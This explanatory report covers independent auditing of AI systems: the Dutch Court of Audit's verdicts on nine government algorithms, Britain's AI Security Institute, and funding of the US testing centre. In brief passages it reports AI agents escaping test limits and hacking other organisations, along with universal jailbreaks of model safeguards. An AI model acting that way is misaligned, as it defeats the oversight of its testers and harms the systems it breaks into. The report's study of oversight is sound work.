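# Independent evaluation and audit of AI systems by public regulators: what it requires and how it should be funded

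## What an audit of an AI system involves

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic check of whether the system or its developer meets stated criteria, carried out by someone other than the people responsible for the system. Auditors have checked company accounts and aircraft this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely only on public information and publicly available products. Governments increasingly want more than that. Some test AI systems with their own staff, and others require companies to hire an outside auditor. What these checks can find, and whether anyone acts on the findings, depends on legal powers, technical skill and money.

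Evaluation means measuring what an AI system does or can do, by tests, experiments or observation in use. The result may be just a number, such as the share of chemistry questions a model answers correctly. In an audit, the auditor must compare that result with a standard and reach a verdict. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own audit team, from audits by outsiders. They write that the public puts little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Assurance is the broadest term, covering all the activities that give others grounds to trust a system, including audit, testing, certification and documentation.

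The bodies that do this work have different powers. A regulator is a public body that can by law demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, ruled in 2020 that the tax administration's benefits department had discriminated by using nationality in a risk-scoring algorithm. A public evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests AI systems but cannot compel or punish anyone. A national audit office examines the government's own conduct and reports to parliament, but ministers can disregard its advice. A third-party auditor is a private or non-profit body that audits a developer it does not belong to, regardless of who pays for the audit. Governments can accredit such auditors, which means formally recognising them as competent and independent. The European Union has a similar system, in which member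 states designate independent organisations called "notified bodies" to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale.

### Objects, steps and access

An auditor can examine a developer's governance, its security or the model itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses this division in its comparison of nine auditing regimes from high-risk industries, nearly all of them American. A governance audit examines how a company manages risk, quality and data, including who may stop a release and whether anyone records the reasons. A security audit checks whether an intruder or an employee could steal or alter the model. An audit of the model can include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions; adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour; and studies of how the system affects its users.

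A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may pass every test and still sit on a poorly secured server. It can also cause harm inside the company before any customer has used it, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations.

An audit has three steps: setting the criteria and tests, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Different people can take each step. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved throughout in American aviation. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors. Across the nine regimes studied, the public share of the work tended to be larger where the information was sensitive, verification was expensive, the risks were poorly understood and outsiders stood to suffer serious harm. On that basis, Stein and colleagues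 recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models and leave governance audits, security audits and simpler model tests largely to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes who audits what but does not measure whether the audits worked, so the recommendation holds only if the older industries matched auditors to risks sensibly.

How much an auditor can learn also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and sometimes permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the auditor's own data). White-box access covers the model's internals and the developer's records, though some researchers count the records separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient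 for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to documentation, code, data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access, and argues that a rigorous audit needs it as well as access to the model's internals.

Deeper access matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. Released products usually have safeguards that block certain requests, so an evaluator who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are hiding it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this problem and how query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. Access to the model's written intermediate reasoning helps evaluators interpret refusals.

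*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing. Such tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of system, and show how the system actually behaves, whereas very broad access can expose trade secrets or help someone attack the system. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, so it does not entirely contradict the case for broader access. The access an auditor needs largely depends on what they want to find out. Submitting test applications can reveal a great deal about whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently, but black-box tests reveal little about what a model could do for someone who stole it and removed its safeguards.

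Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The levels reflect both how much access auditors have and how much they must trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors accept much of what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches level one, so auditors of leading AI developers still rely to a fair degree on what those developers tell them. Levels three and four are not yet feasible.

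### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, has published the criteria, method and verdicts of an audit of nine government algorithms, so an outsider can follow the whole process. It first wrote the criteria (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021), because the government had none. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the international association of audit offices, reports that the court drew on existing rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

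The Netherlands Court of Audit's criteria fall under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT controls, and ethics. Each entry pairs a risk with a question. In one, the risk is that an agency builds a model on one year's rules and uses it the next, when the thresholds may have changed, so the auditor has to find out whether the agency keeps the model up to date. The full audit report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), contains eight questions on governance, 24 on model and data, and 15 on privacy, followed by a list on IT controls. Ethics has no list of its own because the Court attached its ethical principles to questions under the other headings.

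The Court chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed most likely to be handled carelessly. It also wanted variety, but seven of the nine were technically simple: decision trees, file matching, a search function and a risk classification. The other two, an image-recognition system for passport photographs and the police's crime-prediction system, learned from data and resemble what most people now call AI. Because it had chosen algorithms likely to have problems, the Court warned against drawing conclusions about government as a whole.

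For each risk, the auditors held interviews and asked the agency to explain how it had limited the risk and to supply documents as proof. At least two people assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it, and the agency could respond with further documents before the Court reached its conclusion. The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk by default, though the context or another safeguard could lower the rating. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high for even one key element.

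Three passed and six failed.

| Agency | What the algorithm does | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether a person is medically fit to drive | Pass | None |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Pass | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Pass | None |
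| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Fail | IT controls |
| Tax administration, benefits department | Helps assess housing-benefit applications | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Fail | IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fail | Outsourcing without clear agreements; IT controls |
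| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Fail | Outsourcing without clear agreements; no privacy assessment; IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Fail | No check for bias; no privacy assessment; IT controls |

The most common fault the Netherlands Court of Audit found was that agencies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This was true of six agencies, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the English summary of the audit, and it had nothing to do with machine learning. The stakes were high, since the system containing the housing-benefit rules calculates 15.8 billion euros in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

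The passport-photo system failed because an outside supplier had built and maintained it under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm, a problem that will recur wherever governments buy AI. The agency could not check whether the software still did its job, or even which variables it used, so it could not tell whether the system rejected some groups' photographs more often than others'. The police system learned from past records. If officers had once patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, its predictions would probably repeat the pattern, but nobody had checked whether they did.

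These findings do not show that an algorithm discriminated. The Algemene Rekenkamer wrote that it could not rule out bias, because most agencies had not looked for it. Its auditors could inspect most of the models and understand them in outline, but their evidence came from documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They do not report running their own tests on the outputs. This was essentially an audit of governance and security that examined the models mostly through their documentation. A pass meant that, on this evidence, an agency had its risks under control.

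The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the findings and promised repairs. After consulting the departments' own information and privacy officers, she was satisfied that the six failed algorithms could stay in use in the meantime. Several agencies disputed the verdicts. In its news release *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and urged the responsible minister to press them, which it had no power to do itself.

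Two years later, the wider picture was not much better. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported a new study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. Around half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. Agencies had themselves put most of their systems in the lowest risk class, and the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) cautioned that "minimal risk" does not mean free of risk. The data protection authority had warned that summer that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

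EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from the association of Europe's national audit offices, brings together work by twelve of them between May 2024 and December 2025. Israel's office led the audit, and the Dutch office did not take part. The twelve offices put a shared list of more than 92 questions to their own governments, on topics from budgets to information security. The audit examined preparedness, so it produced no pass rate to compare with the Dutch one, but it suggests that the Dutch weaknesses are common. All twelve countries reported having a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines on AI. Governments had not consistently built monitoring and evaluation into their AI projects. Where they did measure results, they often measured efficiency and paid less attention to service quality, model performance and risks.

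### Why one check is not enough

Even a thorough audit describes a system only as it was on the day it was audited. Developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares the usual methods of evaluating AI systems and finds that most take place before a system is in use, while audits come afterwards but only occasionally. None of these methods shows what difference the system makes. For a tool that advises hospital doctors, a benchmark can establish that it identifies the right patients, and an audit can confirm that it works as designed. But whether patients recover better also depends on whether doctors follow the advice and how the tool fits into their working day. Finding that out requires comparing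 care with the tool to care without it.

Ho and colleagues describe a trial in Colorado that used a randomly chosen control group. Researchers at Stanford University worked with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor to test a generative AI assistant that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. The staff liked it, and results were better than historical figures, but the assistant saved no time compared with the control group. An agency that had relied on user feedback and a before-and-after comparison, as agencies usually do, would have bought the tool for a time saving it did not deliver. Decisions may also have varied less from one reviewer to another, a benefit nobody had set out to find.

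Continuous measurement is not enough if the agency measures the wrong things. The US Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten its target on every performance measure. The measures included uptime and the value of narcotics seized, but none covered accuracy or false alarms.

Ho and colleagues propose that agencies put more effort into evaluating AI systems when the stakes are higher. Agencies would track performance measures for every system, contractually require suppliers to monitor quality, and reserve randomised trials for the most consequential uses. This requires a right to test, which buyers can lose without noticing. The article describes a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, but got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal guidance now requires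 agencies' AI contracts to allow for monitoring and independent evaluation, though a later administration could withdraw it.

One objection to this testing is that it slows adoption and costs money. Advocates accept that evaluation can turn into procedure for its own sake, but reply that it also steers buyers towards products that work. That reply is weakest for trials, which can take so long that the supplier has replaced the model before the results are in. A more practical schedule ties checks to change. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that when an update to an AI system in effect changes the rule a government agency applies, the agency should have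 to go through a new legal process, as it would if it rewrote the rule.

### Four questions for any public check

Countries check AI systems in such different ways that a common set of questions helps in comparing them. One question is what access the auditing body can demand, because a body that depends on a company's goodwill may see only what the company is willing to show. The Dutch auditors could inspect most of the models they asked about, but not the passport-photo software, because the agency using it had no right to inspect it either.

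An audit also depends on what the auditing body's staff can do with the access they get. White-box access helps little if nobody on staff can use it, and all twelve countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts.

Audits can be funded through general taxation, a levy (a compulsory charge on supervised companies that pays for their supervision) or a set-aside (a fixed share of a project's budget reserved for a purpose such as evaluation). Often the audited company pays an auditor it chooses, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

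Finally, audit bodies differ in what they can do about a bad result. Some can impose a fine or keep a product off the market. Others can only publish their findings, and any action is then up to those who read them, such as a minister, a buyer, or the company itself.

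## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests frontier models, often before their developers release them. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. The institute has money and skilled staff, but it cannot make a company hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release.

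*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, explains why the government wanted to test models itself. Developers do their own safety research, but to no common standard. Some tests also concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. For example, a tester needs to know how to make a particular weapon to judge whether a model's instructions for making it would work.

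### How the institute tests a model

The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In its accounts for 2025–26, the science and technology department that housed the institute reported that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). In describing its work, the institute mentions early access to models and "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but it does not give the terms of the agreements or say how long a test usually takes.

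Some of the tests examine how much a model would help someone carry out a cyber attack or do dangerous work in biology or chemistry, whether it can conduct AI research or copy itself unaided, and how far it can sway people's opinions. In others, testers attack the model's safeguards to see whether they can make it help with something it should refuse. The institute also studies whether systems behave as their developers intend, and how people could keep control of a system that did not.

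The result of a test can depend on how much the testers spend. In July 2026 the institute warned that people should read any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails to break into a network in a low-budget test may succeed with more attempts and more time. A criminal group or a hostile state may be willing to pay for those, so a low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is. The institute concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A public evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few thoroughly.

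The institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. Shared software lets a second team rerun a test and see whether it gets the same result, provided that team also has access to the model.

In July 2026, one of the institute's tests had effects outside the test environment. This implies that a public evaluator needs staff who can isolate a system, monitor it and shut it down, as well as staff who can design good tests.

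The institute gives its results directly to the developer, but the public gets less detail. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings inform the institute's day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, and help companies decide how to release a model. The institute's main publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, aggregates results to show the general direction of progress, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. Buyers cannot use aggregated results to compare developers or check whether a company fixed what the testers found. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, named every agency it examined and gave each a pass or a fail.

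### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered two years of tests on more than 30 models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and were helping people without expertise succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The second finding is more worrying, because a high score on a knowledge test does not show that anyone could use the knowledge, and watching novices at work gives a much better measure of the real risk.

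The institute measured the length of the cyber security tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction. For some kinds of task, that length was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to nearly three in a year. The figures are now a year old, and newer models have almost certainly overtaken them.

The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, Computer Weekly reported. They also found "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours. That is a real gain against casual misuse, but it would hardly stop a determined attacker with the right skills.

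It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to the institute. Ministers say that it works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a model is in wide use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's accounts, credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But developers also have their own security teams and reasons to stop misuse, and they decide whether to fix a weakness. These figures do not separate the developers' contribution from the institute's.

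The institute has a more visible influence on ministers. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the institute published the letter as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, provides the transcript. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. The institute also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human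 control, calls for global action* (2026). These expert judgements about the future are less certain than the test results, but they led Burnham to announce a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### Money, staff and the rules for hiring them

The institute puts its funding at £66 million a financial year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in Britain's national research machines. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, nearly twice its existing annual budget.

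All this money is public, so the companies do not choose or pay their tester as they would a private auditor. But the government does have some financial ties to them. The same October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government is accepting a large benefit from two companies whose products it tests.

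By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, of whom more than 100 were technical. In a job advertisement, *Director AISI*, it described these technical staff as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Two people of equal rank run the institute. A chief research officer leads the science, and a director handles policy, national security and operations. By June 2026 the institute had also awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

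Few governments have managed to gather so many specialists, and Britain had to relax its ordinary hiring rules to do it. The law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that it needed highly specialised AI skills it could not find in government. People with those skills were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called "class approvals". The institute may appoint a limited number of people without open competition, as long as the posts are of an agreed type and each candidate goes through technical and behavioural interviews. It must report on how it uses the arrangement. The commission later raised the limit and offered the same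 approach to other organisations.

Several of the posts filled this way are senior. The commission's list of appointments, *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), includes the institute's heads of testing and of alignment. The head of testing has a 24-month temporary appointment. Short terms suit people who would not want a civil service career, but they mean the institute must keep replacing its most valuable staff. The commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists AI as a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

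The institute's documented privileges concern how and how quickly it hires more than what it pays. The salary for the director's post is £100,000 to £162,500, plus a pension contribution of almost 29%. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. Staff are presumably giving up some income in return for interesting work, influence and early access to new models. If so, losing that access would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

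Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by building one. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience makes the tests better, but it also means that testers may be assessing former colleagues or companies they would like to work for next.

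### Seventeen days without early access

In May 2024, when the institute was six months old, a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The access agreements that followed seemed to resolve the concern. The department did not include losing access to models among its ten principal risks for 2025–26, and it mentioned geopolitical conditions only as a threat to economic growth.

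The first signs of trouble came in the summer of 2026, when the United States delayed British access to particular advanced models, according to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee. At a hearing on 8 July, recorded in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne raised the recent delays and asked how Britain could depend less on American technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked mostly about securing computer chips.

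On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. One explanation was that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The other was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

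Britain could ease the security worry. The British defence think tank RUSI has proposed ways of giving outside evaluators secure access, with agreed levels for different purposes, and its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. But better security in Britain would not satisfy an American government that wanted to test models first on principle.

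The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object to the request, and that Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

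*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing their own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the institute losing access and regaining it.

A seventeen-day interruption can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing, which is useful only between the time a model is ready to test and the time customers get it. More importantly, the institute had no means of ending the interruption. Its agreements were with the developers, who suspended access at the US government's request and restored it because that government reversed its position. The interruption was short, and defenders of the voluntary system can point out that the system recovered without a law, a court case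 or a lasting quarrel.

A British law might not have prevented this. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Parliament cannot order them to send a model abroad against their own government's wishes. Parliament could make access a condition of selling the model in Britain, but a developer might well postpone its British launch rather than displease the White House. Such a law would give Britain more bargaining power than it had in September, without guaranteeing that it would see the model.

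The institute can test the many open-weight models without anyone's permission, because they are free for anyone to download and run. Chinese developers in particular are releasing such models. Everyone else gets them at the same time as the institute, so its testers can warn people about a dangerous model but cannot keep it from them.

### The Commons committee's case for legal powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also chaired by Byrne, opened an inquiry two days after the reported reversal. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of four large developers, and then from the institute and government officials, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18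 November.

The committee praised the institute's work but argued that voluntary cooperation is too weak a basis for it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a developer will disclose an accident, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". Even if every developer cooperated fully, a developer could still release a model that the institute judged too dangerous.

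The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. No public body has a statutory right to examine a model, and Britain lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report serious incidents, and controls on how they train, contain and use models internally are too weak. Nobody has adequate powers to restrict or stop a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better redress for people who are harmed, and more protection for whistleblowers.

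The remaining gap, which the committee lists first, is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk it will accept. Without these criteria, the institute can measure how well a model performs a cyber attack but cannot say whether the model has failed. The committee says that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, with research institutions informing its decisions. Under this arrangement, the institute supplies the evidence and a body with legal authority acts on it.

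Statutory access would be the easiest of these powers to add, because the institute already has the staff to use it. A power to stop a release would be harder to use well, because whoever held it would have to act on incomplete evidence against a company that knows its model better and stands to lose a lot of money from a delay. The committee does not expect any single law to be enough, so it suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement.

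The government has not committed to legal powers over access. In a letter on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September, the day before the news from Washington, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

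Burnham went further on 30 November by proposing four principles for an international agreement, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The prime minister told Byrne's fellow committee chairs that these experts might even work inside the laboratories, which would let them see models in internal use long before release. For now, though, the government is only requesting transparency from the companies and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Before the G20 meeting in Miami, the institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards, which could begin to supply the missing criteria.

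Byrne doubted the companies would cooperate and told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were themselves worried and had said intervention was needed.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

If Britain creates a regulator, it could give the new powers to the institute or to another body. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to become an independent regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. One advantage is that the people who understand a test result would decide what to do about it. Specialists are also scarce, and a second body would compete with the institute for the same few hundred people. The Dutch audit shows the risk of leaving an auditor without enforcement powers, since the algorithms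 that failed stayed in use.

The first argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies would be more guarded with an official who might later fine them. Developers show the institute unfinished models and discuss weaknesses with it, and it learns a good deal from this. A regulator can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and a cooperative engineer will often mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

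The institute also advises companies on how to improve their safeguards. If it then had to rule on whether those safeguards were adequate, it would be judging its own advice. Its hiring arrangements are also better suited to research than to enforcement. An order to withdraw a product needs to survive a legal challenge, which may take longer than a tester's two-year appointment.

If testing and enforcement are separate, a regulator without its own experts would depend on the institute to interpret results and would struggle to defend a decision that a developer contested. It would therefore need its own technical staff, though a smaller one. On balance, the evidence from Britain still favours two bodies. The institute's tests have worked reasonably well without enforcement powers. The problem in September was access, which Parliament could require without giving the institute those powers.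 A regulator could demand the model, pass it to the institute for testing, and have a duty to respond publicly to the findings. Nobody has yet tried this with frontier models, so the argument rests mainly on how people tend to behave when they deal with inspectors.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. It could help private assurance firms become trustworthy suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and study ways to verify developers' claims or trace what AI agents do. Much of this work would survive another quarrel with Washington, but it would not replace examining the newest models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly.

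Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator in November 2026, two months after news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system there. A regulator would, by definition, have the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It would face the same difficulty with foreign developers, and perhaps a worse one, since a company would lose less by staying out of Australia's smaller market. It would also need people who can test a frontier model. It might be able to borrow some from the British institute, since Burnham has offered to open the institute's expertise to other countries.

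## The United States: government testing before release

Most of the companies the British institute depends on are American, so the United States government has power over them that Britain lacks. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not have that power and tests models by agreement, as the British institute does, but with far less money. Other parts of the government can keep a model from its users, and in June 2026 they held back models made by two developers.

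### What CAISI tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It opened in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most writing about the centre uses the name CAISI.

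NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons among the centre's tasks. The centre also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It is the industry's main contact in government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its staff therefore have to look for faults in the products of companies whose interests they also represent.

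Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

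The announcement gave no results from those evaluations. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But in August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but legislators and buyers cannot learn from it how a given model performed.

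### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, according to a letter to House appropriations leaders posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A commercial blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, gives the same $10 million figure for 2024 and 2025. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 total to about $15 million by the Institute for Progress's count.

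The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. In November 2026, a month into that fiscal year, ABC News still reported the allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has put the need at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Institute for Progress allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, plus roughly 30% for further overheads, contractors and computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 people, $15 million for 33 and $84 million for 185. Britain's institute has about 200. The American figures are converted from budgets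 and are not head counts, but they give an idea of the gap.

Some Republicans have supported more funding for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give the centre a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST. Developers' money would bring back some of the conflict of interest that public funding avoids, though the think tank intends it for fellowships and partnerships and would have Congress fund the core work.

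The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has filled in since then. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

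Critics of the move told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The British institute is also part of government, but it publishes at least its aggregate results. When a tester publishes few results, outsiders have little chance of noticing whether anyone has softened them.

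### The June order and two interventions

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyber attacks unaided. According to the Institute for Progress, the government was largely unprepared. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, and weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use it.

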